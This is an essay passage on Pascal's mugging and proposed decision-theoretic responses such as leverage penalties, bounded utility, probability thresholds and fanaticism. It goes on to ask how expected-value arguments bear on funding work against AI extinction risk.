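Giving the mugger's story a very low prior probability becomes a problem if he is telling the truth. Suppose he offers to save a googolplex lives, and his victim gives his story a probability of one in a googolplex. He then opens a gap in the sky that the whole street can see. To take his story seriously, she would need on the order of a googol bits of evidence, but her eyes send her brain only about a million bits a second. It will also always be more likely that her neurons have malfunctioned and produced a false experience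 than that he is telling the truth. So she keeps refusing. Yudkowsky calls her a Muggle, after the people without magic in Harry Potter.

The Muggle would also make a bad physicist. Yudkowsky imagines a colleague showing her simple equations that fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. If the equations are true, our descendants could create a googolplex people, and whether they get the chance depends on us. She has to reject the equations, however well they fit.

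Yudkowsky thinks the penalty is harmless for stakes that fit inside the known universe. Suppose the future could hold $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far determine whether it does. The penalty puts the probability of humans being in this position at about 1 in $10^{68}$, but 226 bits of evidence can overcome that, and a person gets far more than 226 bits by looking around a room.

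Even the Muggle can act sensibly without believing the mugger. Suppose the gap in the sky was a billion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false. Her probability that it is true then rises from 1/N to a billion/N. With N lives at stake, the expected number saved is a billion, so she hands over the five dollars while insisting that he is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky found this a bit too clever. In her place, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake, and he wanted an AI to be able to do the same. But he hadn't worked out exactly how, and he called the problem wide open.

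The EA Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the general strategy of being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that an agent who penalizes large stakes may still take some long shots and may meet evidence that overcomes the penalty.

Yudkowsky had said in 2007 that an event doesn't become less likely just because it would be terrible. Hanson's argument is consistent with this, since it lowers the probability of a claim because it puts someone in an unusual position, not because the loss is large. But it then applies less well to Bostrom's mugger, who offers happy days to Pascal alone. We could extend it by saying that someone with 1,000 quadrillion days to live is very unlikely to find himself in the first 30,000. That requires Pascal to reason as if the present were a moment picked at random from his life, which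 is much more disputed.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

Bounded utility leaves the probabilities alone. Suppose the utility of saving $n$ lives is

$$U(n) = \frac{n}{n + 1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

One answer is to bound utility, so that saving a billion people has a utility of 0.5 and no number of lives reaches 1. If a charity can save a life for 5,000 dollars, giving it five dollars saves a thousandth of a life on average, which has a utility of about one in a trillion. Because utility can't exceed 1, the expected utility of the mugger's offer can't exceed the chance that he is honest. Anyone who puts that chance below one in a trillion should keep the money or give it to the charity, however many lives he promises. De Blanc showed that bounding utility also makes expected utilities converge.

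A ceiling on utility doesn't have to change how we rank outcomes. We can score them on an unlimited scale and then compress the scale to fit under the ceiling, which keeps them in the same order and changes only choices that involve risk. A person close to her limit can therefore still prefer curing 1,000,001 people of cancer to curing 1,000,000 and receiving a dollar. Some people worry that large numbers stop mattering near the ceiling, and one reader suggested in the comments under the LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* that she would take the dollar.

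Those can change a great deal. Suppose a trillion people are in danger. One plan is certain to rescue 10 billion of them, picked at random, so each person has a 1% chance of living. Another has a 90% chance of rescuing everybody. With the formula above, the first plan has an expected utility of 0.909 and the second 0.899, so by that measure we should choose the first plan, even though every person is far more likely to live under the second. This severely violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem. Raising the ceiling on utility only moves the problem to larger numbers.

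Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a coin flip that gives you an hour of misery on tails and $10^{10}$ years of happiness on heads. You can increase the happiness to $10^{80}$ years if you accept one more second of misery on tails. If utility has a ceiling and $10^{10}$ years of happiness is already close enough to it, you should decline.

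A theory with a ceiling can still favor long shots. In another of their examples, the people of Utopia believe their history has been wonderful, but historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy that hid past horrors. The government can give a modest benefit to everyone alive, which will work if the accepted history is true, or to only a few people, which will work only if there was a conspiracy. If the accepted history is true, the world is already near the ceiling and the benefits add almost nothing. A bounded theory can therefore favor the second option, even though it will probably fail.

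One problem with a ceiling on utility is that it makes the value of helping someone now depend on how well other people fared long ago. Yudkowsky therefore can't both adopt a ceiling and keep the premise he uses to justify multiplying the value of a life by the number of lives.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. A person who does this can dismiss the mugger however many lives he claims are at stake, but it is hard to say which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

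*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring a type of event if you can expect it to happen to you less than once in your lifetime. Suppose you could accept one deal a second for 60 years, each with a 1 in $10^{21}$ chance of creating $10^{100}$ happy lives. After about 1.9 billion deals, the chance that none had paid off would still be 0.999999999998. You would almost certainly never see the average payoff that makes the deals look attractive.

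By the post's own account, this threshold is too high, because most people never have a serious car crash and so would have no reason to wear a seat belt. One reader described how to make money from people who follow such a policy. An organizer offers 10,000 free tickets, of which 9,999 pay the holder a dollar and one costs the holder 20,000 dollars. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will accept a ticket, and the organizer makes 10,001 dollars once all the tickets are taken.

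We could lower the threshold, but people sensibly guard against very small risks. According to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, and a single safety check prevents only a fraction of those, yet we still expect pilots to do the checks. A threshold that keeps the checks and excludes the mugger may well exist, since the probability of magic powers is far below one in a billion. But any exact figure is arbitrary, and the agent behaves very differently on either side of it. Under the lifetime rule, someone who expects to live for 80 years should devote everything to preventing a sufficiently terrible event that happens every 79.99 years, but ignore it if it happens every 80.01 years.

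Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how we describe it. Another commenter imagined an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each disease's risk is negligible on its own, but if the diseases are independent, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

Beckstead and Thomas fix this with a rule they call tail discounting. An agent following it ranks an option's possible results from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. A 63% chance is far too large to fall in either end, so the diseases count again. But risks can also be spread over many decisions. Under this rule, a driver who faces a one-in-ten-million chance of death on each trip can ignore it every time, even though the risk adds up to 1 in 200 over 50,000 trips.

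The repaired rule also has a sharp threshold. Creating $10^{80}$ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one such life with a probability just above it. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no ceiling, a gamble with a 0.000011 chance of success can still beat any certain good, so a mugger just below the threshold would only have to make himself slightly more believable.

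### Shrinking rough estimates

Karnofsky thinks the main mistake is to take the mugger's number at face value. He argued this in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), written for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded. He starts with restaurant ratings, where most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over an average of 5 stars from three. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average rating, to every beer's real ones. By that method, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

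To apply this to good deeds, Karnofsky treats an estimate as a noisy measurement of the true value. Suppose your experience of how much your actions achieve follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a new action has a value of $X$, and the error in this estimate also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $s$. Bayes's rule then averages the two means, 0 and $X$, and weights each by one over its variance:

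$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{0 \times 1 + X \times \frac{1}{s^2}}{1 + \frac{1}{s^2}} = \frac{X}{1+s^2}$$

A wild guess could easily be wrong by its own size. In that case $s$ equals $X$, and the adjusted value is $X/(1+X^2)$.

| Estimate | Adjusted value if the error is 1 | Adjusted value if the error is as large as the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.010 |
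| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

When estimates are rough, bigger claims get less weight. A threat to harm one person carries more weight than a threat to harm 100, and a threat to harm 3^^^3 people carries practically none. Karnofsky contrasts this with the usual attempt at caution, which is to assume the estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiply it by 0.0001. A big enough claim still outweighs other considerations after that discount.

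The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which treats extreme values as almost impossible. An action 10 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of less than 1 in $10^{23}$. A Cauchy curve looks similar in the middle, but its tails thin out only with the square of the distance. If we use it and keep everything else the same, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95 as the claim grows, instead of falling towards zero. With still fatter tails, the adjusted value rises without limit and the mugging works again. Solomonoff's prior has extremely fat tails, because short programs can produce enormous numbers.

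The philosopher Toby Ord raised this in the comments. He agreed that rough estimates need adjusting, but said that neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version is right for the mugger. Karnofsky replied that they were more reasonable than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument didn't need them. Karnofsky is probably right about charities, where we have some experience of how widely results vary. But the mugging is different, because nobody has experience of how often strangers control other universes, and the mugger is either lying or not, so his number isn't a measurement with a margin of error.

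The adjustment also requires someone to judge what is normal. When BeerAdvocate reduced its number of imaginary reviews, little-known beers overtook mainstream ones at the top of its list. Karnofsky said he couldn't usefully state the right prior for charities and preferred to rely on intuition. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for him and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought that maximizing expected value might be the right goal in the abstract but that explicit calculations often mislead. A programmer building Yudkowsky's AI can't rely on intuition as a donor can, because the programmer has to write down a prior.

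### Accepting the gamble

Some philosophers prefer to keep the unlimited calculation and accept what it recommends. They call this view fanaticism: for any certain good and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite good is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* gives the example of a donor who can either save one life for certain or fund speculative physics that has a minute chance of leading to an arbitrarily large number of blissful lives. A fanatic funds the physics if the number is large enough.

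Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid this view, which they call recklessness. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems well worth the risk, so you accept. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than a 1 in $10^{21}$ chance of working, and you die that night. Yudkowsky had published nearly the same bargain in 2009 and credited the idea to Wei Dai.

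There are three ways to respond. You can say that at least one swap was a mistake, so that a tiny loss of probability sometimes outweighs any gain, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and both ceilings and thresholds lead to it. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism. Or you can give up transitivity and say that every swap improved your position but the whole series didn't.

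Timidity seems less reasonable once we look at the swaps it rules out. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. Engineers could alter it to save 10,000, but one time in a hundred when it switches on, it would save only 999. A further change would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. With each change, the machine almost always saves ten times as many people when it switches on, and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 changes, it has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ people and otherwise saves nobody. A sufficiently timid person prefers the original machine, and so has to object to at least one of the changes.

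But fanaticism also has strange implications. Suppose a lottery offers a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on forever. If value is proportional to lives saved, the lottery's expected value is infinite. Every outcome is finite, so whatever the player wins, they would rather have a fresh ticket. The ticket is therefore better than every outcome it could have. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any fanatical theory ranks some lottery above all of its possible outcomes in this way, even if the theory doesn't use expected utility, as long as it includes transitivity and a very weak principle about sure improvements. Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, which brings back Pascal's original wager.

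For Yudkowsky's AI, accepting fanaticism isn't even a way of reaching a decision, because de Blanc's theorem still applies.

### Distant galaxies and the Indus Valley

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. His main argument uses our uncertainty about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, which nothing we do can change. He shows that if fanaticism is false, a risky option can be no better than a safe one when we consider the two alone, but better once we include this uncertainty. Yet if archaeologists discovered exactly how people had lived there, we would go back to thinking that the risky option was no better, whatever they had found. It seems absurd to choose the risky option when we already know that more information would make us stop preferring it.

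Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics face the same absurdity. Of two separate lotteries of the endless kind, the one with slightly better prizes is the better lottery. But whatever it pays is finite, so once we learn the amount, an unplayed ticket for the other lottery is worth more. We again prefer an option even though we know we won't prefer it once we learn how it turns out. Wilkinson's argument therefore relies on a principle that fanatics can't accept either.

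Russell also examines Beckstead and Thomas's argument that timid people have to let events in distant galaxies affect their choices. He uses three lotteries for creating happy lives. In each, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and also tosses a separate bonus coin.

| Lives created if the first heads comes on | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, whatever the bonus coin shows | 2 | 4 | 8 |
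| X, if the bonus coin lands heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X, if the bonus coin lands tails | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y, if the bonus coin lands heads | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y, if the bonus coin lands tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W is better than either because it has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. If distant events never matter, playing W both here and in a far galaxy must then be better than playing X here and Y there. But the last row shows that X and Y together always create as many lives as two copies of W. If only the number of lives counts, neither pair can be better than the other, so distant events must sometimes matter, whether or not we are fanatics.

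We can avoid the contradiction by saying that distant events are irrelevant only when a gamble has finitely many possible results. That weaker principle still supports fanaticism, but Russell sees no clear reason to accept it while rejecting the general one. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that all "the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

Bottomley and Williamson (2024) continued the exchange in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, published in the January 2025 issue of the same journal as Wilkinson's paper. They reject fanaticism and argue that a rational person's attitude to risk can depend on how much is at stake. If they keep transitivity, they still have to be timid about some of the devil's swaps.

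A fanatic's ordinary life would also be exhausting. In Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims that the brewery also makes vaccines, that a plague is coming, and that the vaccine plant will lose its electricity without another two pounds. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that the pint would make the difference at one in a million. Since there could be ten quadrillion future people, buying the pint saves ten lives on average. Even if humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway, it still saves a tenth of a life on average, so Pascal pays. The stranger then warns him that every choice is like this. He says Pascal should even drive to a different grocery shop if the usual route takes him closer to a diplomatic building, because he might crash into an envoy who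 is about to prevent a nuclear war.

This version of the mugging requires neither magic powers nor numbers so large that they need up-arrow notation. A ceiling on utility blocks it only if the ceiling is low enough to make ten quadrillion lives worth far less than ten quadrillion times the value of one life.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas's puzzle by arguing that people can set the theory aside when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. Yudkowsky did much the same when he kept his five dollars. The weakness of both responses is that they give no way to tell where the theory stops working.

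### What each answer gives up

An agent can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still refuse the mugger, for instance if its utility has a ceiling. The argument for paying needs two further premises, that value grows without limit as the number of lives increases and that probabilities shrink more slowly than the stakes can grow. A ceiling on utility contradicts the first premise, and the leverage penalty and Karnofsky's adjustment contradict the second.

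| Answer | Axioms it breaks | What else it asks people to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage penalty | None | The belief that strong enough evidence could convince you that you can save a googolplex people |
| Ceiling on utility | None | The belief that a life counts the same however many others are saved |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Continuity and independence | The belief that many small risks matter as much as the large one they add up to |
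| Karnofsky's adjustment, with a bell curve | None | Solomonoff's rule that simple hypotheses deserve a fair hearing however much is at stake |
| Fanaticism | None, if gambles have finitely many results | The belief that a great good for certain is better than almost certainly nothing |
| Accepting every swap but not the series | Transitivity | The belief that a series of improvements leaves you better off |

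## Expected value as a reason to work on AI risk

Yudkowsky taught people about bias partly because he wanted their support for AI research. In an interview that the mathematician John Baez published in 2011, Yudkowsky said that saving the world through AI research couldn't compete with a charity for "Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience knew about scope insensitivity, about the habit of judging by feeling, and about marginal expected utility, which is the good that the next dollar or hour would do. He had spent a few years failing to get other people involved, then went back and explained the basics. He said that his institute had since grown faster and attracted more interesting people. The growth may have had other causes.

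Baez had recently left pure mathematics and was considering environmental work when Yudkowsky told him to look for a problem with high impact, high variance, points of leverage and few people working on it. Yudkowsky thought that no other problem could match AI on even three of these criteria. He argued that even a large chance of saving 95% of the world's species instead of 80% could hardly compete with a tiny chance of preventing human extinction.

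The argument partly persuaded John Baez. In the LessWrong thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, he said the interview had helped him decide against the usual kind of environmentalism. But he didn't switch to AI, and said he might prefer a high chance of doing a little good, such as by teaching mathematics, to a tiny chance of doing a lot. A commenter answered that anyone who chooses consistently is maximizing some utility function and can't be averse to risks in utility itself. That is true, but Baez's preference is consistent with it, because his utility could rise more slowly than the number of people he helps. Baez added that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes a chooser who can rank all the options, and that people changing careers can't list them all.

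### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supplied the numbers for this kind of argument. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about $10^{13}$ stars. Future computers might get $10^{42}$ operations a second out of each star, and a human brain may need about $10^{17}$. The supercluster could therefore support

$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

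simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the stars costs $10^{38}$ lives. Even if we count only biological humans, with 10 billion around each star, a delay of one second costs more than 10 trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses very little of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. For a utilitarian, he wrote, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" therefore simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk of extinction or of some permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*,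 people now usually use the phrase for the value lost by failing to expand, whereas Bostrom used it for the value lost through delay.

His calculation assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on how many other lives there are or when it is lived. The first assumption is the premise behind "shut up and multiply". Bostrom thought it would be enough for some significant part of what matters to add up in this way. Some readers took the paper as advice about giving. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on an investor's blog, summarized it as a case for directing philanthropy mainly at preventing extinction.

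Bostrom later raised his estimate to $10^{52}$ lives of a century each. He supposed that this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone could cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He valued this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or $10^{20}$. But his own inputs give

$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}$$

lives, which is 10 billion times more. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because both numbers dwarf anything else a donor could achieve.

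### What a million dollars buys

Suppose 100 billion dollars of research would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, and every dollar contributes equally. A donation of 1 million dollars would then cut the chance by 1 in 10 million. If a malaria charity can save a life for 5,000 dollars, the same donation to that charity would save 200 lives. The next table shows how many lives the research would save on average, using four population figures that Karnofsky lists in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*.

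| Lives that depend on avoiding extinction | Risk falls by 1 in 10 million | Risk falls by a millionth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, the people alive today | 800 | 0.0008 |
| 80 billion, the next ten generations | 8,000 | 0.008 |
| 625 quadrillion, from Our World in Data | 62.5 billion | 62,500 |
| $10^{46}$, from Bostrom | $10^{39}$ | $10^{33}$ |

Someone who overestimated the effect of the research by a factor of a million should use the last column instead of the middle one. This changes the decision in the first two rows, where fighting malaria is now expected to save more lives. In the last two rows, AI research is still expected to save far more. The critics were worried because a donor who relies on those rows hardly needs to find out whether the research works.

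### "Even a chance"

Karnofsky thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that people were wrong to laugh them off, but he didn't consider the Singularity Institute a good place to donate (GiveWell, 2010). He gave his reasons two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on LessWrong. He disputed the institute's picture of how an advanced AI would behave. He also doubted the institute itself, because it had few impressive endorsements and had done little to test its own abilities. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

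Karnofsky also saw no good evidence that the institute's staff were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays, enjoyed them and disagreed with little. But he thought they were no more evidence of rationality than enjoyable essays about basketball would be of skill at the game. The criticism was awkward for the institute because it had used those essays to win supporters.

When Karnofsky raised such doubts, supporters often told him that the goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the arguments were weak and the chance of success was tiny. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging and rejected it for the same reason he adjusts other rough estimates, and he pointed out that the institute's most prominent figures rejected it too. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the post and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct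 or still lacked a clear published answer.

Another of Karnofsky's claims is even harder to answer with large numbers. He thought that the institute would probably have no effect on the risk of extinction, but that any effect it did have would increase the risk. If $N$ lives are at stake, the expected number saved is

$$(p_{\text{prevents}} - p_{\text{causes}}) \times N$$

where the two probabilities are the chances that the institute's work prevents extinction and that it causes it. A larger $N$ makes a good organization look better and a harmful one look worse, so donors have more reason to check which kind they are funding.

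In January 2014 the two sides met for a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. Karnofsky complained that people kept referring him to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as if it settled where to give, although it doesn't address whether anyone is already working on a risk. Muehlhauser knew of a LessWrong user who had donated because of a rough calculation that Anna Salamon presented in 2009, but said Salamon no longer considered it robust. Yudkowsky reread the paper and found nothing wrong in it, but agreed that it could have used a caveat, since charities focused explicitly on extinction may not be the best way to prevent it. He also guessed that AI safety research could make good use of only about 10 million dollars a year, and said he might start to worry about engineered viruses even before it had that much. This is marginal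 reasoning of the kind he had wanted to teach, and it gives a much more modest answer than multiplying by $10^{52}$.

### Matthews, Alexander and the extra zeroes

The charge of Pascal's mugging reached a wider audience in 2015. One contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) called worry about superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid" and blamed it on Pascal's mugging. That August, the Vox columnist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google. In excerpts included in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), people there told him that even a minuscule reduction in AI risk matters more than global poverty, because $10^{52}$ future people are at stake. He replied that this logic could justify just about anything.

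The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes another of Matthews's complaints, that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected its members' class position and interests. Work on AI risk still received little money. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers.

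Matthews also argued that nobody can tell whether a 1,000-dollar donation to MIRI lowers the risk by $10^{-17}$ or by something like $10^{-66}$. With $10^{52}$ lives at stake, the donation would be brilliant in the first case and worthless in the second.

Scott Alexander replied on 12 August with *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when he is swept up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and caught in a terrorist bombing. In the same story, an election between Trump and Sanders ends in a tie, and the researcher wins the same lottery two weeks in a row. Alexander multiplied the probabilities of these events and got $10^{-65}$, ten times the probability Matthews had treated as a reasonable guess. He argued that people may have to make up numbers, but they should check whether they can believe them.

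This is a good objection to $10^{-66}$ as an estimate of the probability that AI safety work will succeed. It is a weaker objection when the estimate is for a donation, because a donation's effect is the difference between the probability of success with it and without it. That difference can be negative or extremely small even when neither probability is extremely small. Alexander's standard is also easy to meet. With $10^{52}$ lives at stake, reducing the risk by $10^{-40}$ would still save a trillion people on average, and hardly anyone can judge intuitively whether $10^{-40}$ is too high.

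Alexander agreed that the mugging argument was philosophically shaky, and said that people who worried about AI risk rarely used it. Karnofsky and Matthews had heard it often. They may all have been right, because Alexander was thinking of the movement's leading writers, while the other two were describing conversations with its supporters. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to charities that work on existential risk. He said he couldn't justify this and called it an exception to preserve his sanity.

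### Yudkowsky's odds

Yudkowsky (2009) answered the charge years before Matthews made it. In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, he argued that people see an enormous payoff, think of Pascal and dismiss the argument without asking how likely the payoff is. Pascal's wager goes wrong because the probability is tiny, and a large payoff doesn't make a probability small.

His 2013 post *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* illustrates this with a story from the early days of nuclear physics. Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea of a nuclear chain reaction seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if we might die of it. Yudkowsky thought Fermi's mistake was the 10%, because known physics already suggested that a chain reaction would work, though many people would take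 the story as a lesson in multiplying small probabilities by large stakes. He suspected that Fermi would have said "one percent" if he had expected Rabi's answer, and "one in ten thousand" if he had expected an objection to that as well.

In the same post, Yudkowsky rejected any argument about existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a large impact. He still thought that even a tiny reduction in that risk outweighed ordinary good causes, as he had told Baez. But he saw no need to work on tiny chances of reducing it when there should be medium-sized ones. In the comments, he added that he was usually happy to drop a one-time probability of 0.1% from his calculations. This habit is sensible, but ignoring small probabilities breaks the axioms he had defended against his readers.

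None of this affected his view of AI. In the 2014 conversation he said he thought of AI as a "greater than 50 percent chunk of probability", not as a tail risk. On that estimate, the danger is unlike the mugger's threat, which has only a tiny probability of being real.

### A likely disaster and an unlikely rescuer

But a high chance of disaster doesn't mean anyone has a high chance of preventing it. In the example of the million-dollar donation, the chance of extinction is 10%, the chance that the whole research programme prevents it is 1%, and the chance that the donation makes the difference is 1 in 10 million. Yudkowsky estimated the chance of disaster, while Matthews was asking about the chance that a donation would prevent it.

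A high estimate of the danger can even weaken the case for donating. Karnofsky was less willing to donate to the institute because he thought that if it ever launched an AI of its own design, the result would be disastrous more than 90% of the time, even after 100 of the world's best experts had checked the plans.

In a note added to his 2013 post, Yudkowsky said he would call something Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability. When a large effort can only succeed or fail, each extra dollar must have a tiny chance of deciding the result. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* compares this to voting, which people don't usually call a Pascal's mugging even though a single ballot rarely decides an election.

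Under expected utility theory, a 1 in 10 million chance of success counts the same whether it is a contribution to a large project or an isolated gamble. People who ignore small probabilities need a reason to treat the two differently, and one reason is that contributions to a shared project can add up. If 100,000 donors could each add a 1 in 10 million chance by giving a million dollars, and all of them dismissed that chance as too small, together they would give up a 1% chance of saving everyone. Five-dollar payments to the mugger don't add up to a reasonable chance of success, however many people make them.

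This defence fails if the whole project is very unlikely to succeed. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* considers someone with a 1 in 1 sextillion chance of improving the entire future. At those odds, they would also have to consider whether delaying a stranger on the way home might change which child the stranger conceives, and whether that child would become a moral genius. Such possibilities would be endless, with no good way to compare them. The essay therefore rejects this version of the argument and defends work on AI risk without it.

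### Whether the future is worth that much

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the other factor in the multiplication. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a 2023 paper, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same risk of extinction $r$ and every century that humanity survives has the same value $v$. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

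If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. Eliminating only this century's risk raises it to five. If the risk is 1%, it rises from 99 to 100. The gain is one century's worth of value in either case, because the people we save still have to survive all the later centuries. A person who thinks the world is very dangerous and will stay that way therefore has less reason to expect an astronomical benefit from making one century safe.

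The gain is larger if later centuries are more valuable than this one, but the most important assumption is that the risk stays the same. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries, and eliminating this century's risk gains 2,000. Many people who worry about AI expect something like this, because they think a well-designed superintelligence could protect humanity from almost everything else. Their very large estimates therefore depend not only on the number of stars but also on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

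Thorstad also doubts the population figures. One question in the podcast interview *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk* is whether to estimate future populations from the universe's capacity or from ordinary demographic projections. Ten billion people a century for the next 100 million years would add up to $10^{16}$ lives, which is $10^{36}$ times smaller than Bostrom's figure. The total would approach his only if people were able to fill the stars with simulated minds and wanted to do so.

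### The case without the stars

Advocates can now point to much higher probabilities than the ones Matthews discussed. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. Giving the narrower event a higher probability is the same kind of error that students made about the California flood. These numbers are rough guesses, but they would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for the danger to be Pascalian.

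Other evidence is less precise. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* quotes the 2023 statement in which many leading figures in AI called the risk of extinction a global priority, but the statement gives no probability. Some people who build AI systems are more pessimistic. O'Callahan (2025) writes in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that he works for Google DeepMind and believes AI will most likely be disastrous for humanity.

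With odds like these, the case for working on AI risk no longer depends on future lives in distant galaxies. The "everyone" in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes people alive today. Karnofsky, who Clearer Thinking says now works on safety policy at Anthropic, came to think that the risks from AI are so large and neglected that they would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they affect. He is less convinced that anyone should work on very small risks for the sake of future lives.

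He also has mixed feelings about whether creating a happy life is as good as preventing a death. In *Debating myself*, his utilitarian side argues that extra good lives must count for something. If only bad lives counted, the small chance of a horrible future would make extinction seem desirable. His other side can't find the mistake in this argument but feels trapped by it. He concludes that these arguments alone would lead him to spend a large part of a billion dollars on existential risk, but probably not most of it.

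Some conclusions still depend on counting the vast number of future people. If only people alive today count, the million-dollar donation to AI research saves 800 lives on average, while the same amount spent on malaria saves 200. AI research then saves more lives only if the guess about its effect is less than four times too high, and nobody can estimate the effect that accurately. The present population is enough to make AI risk a serious cause, but anyone who claims it is far better than every other cause has to count future people or be very confident that the work will succeed.

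How much worse extinction is than other disasters also depends on the value of future generations. For people alive today, a catastrophe that kills 99% of them is nearly as bad as one that kills everybody. In 2014 Yudkowsky cared about climate risk mainly because of the small chance that civilization would collapse and never recover. Karnofsky thought that any unprecedented disaster might have that result, and that nobody could forecast well enough to justify a sharp distinction between extinction and other disasters.

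The disagreement is greatest over delay. Bostrom already noted in his paper that people who care only about those now alive have to balance safety against speed, since advanced technology might arrive in time to keep those people from dying of old age. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months. On Bostrom's utilitarian calculation, the same reduction is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

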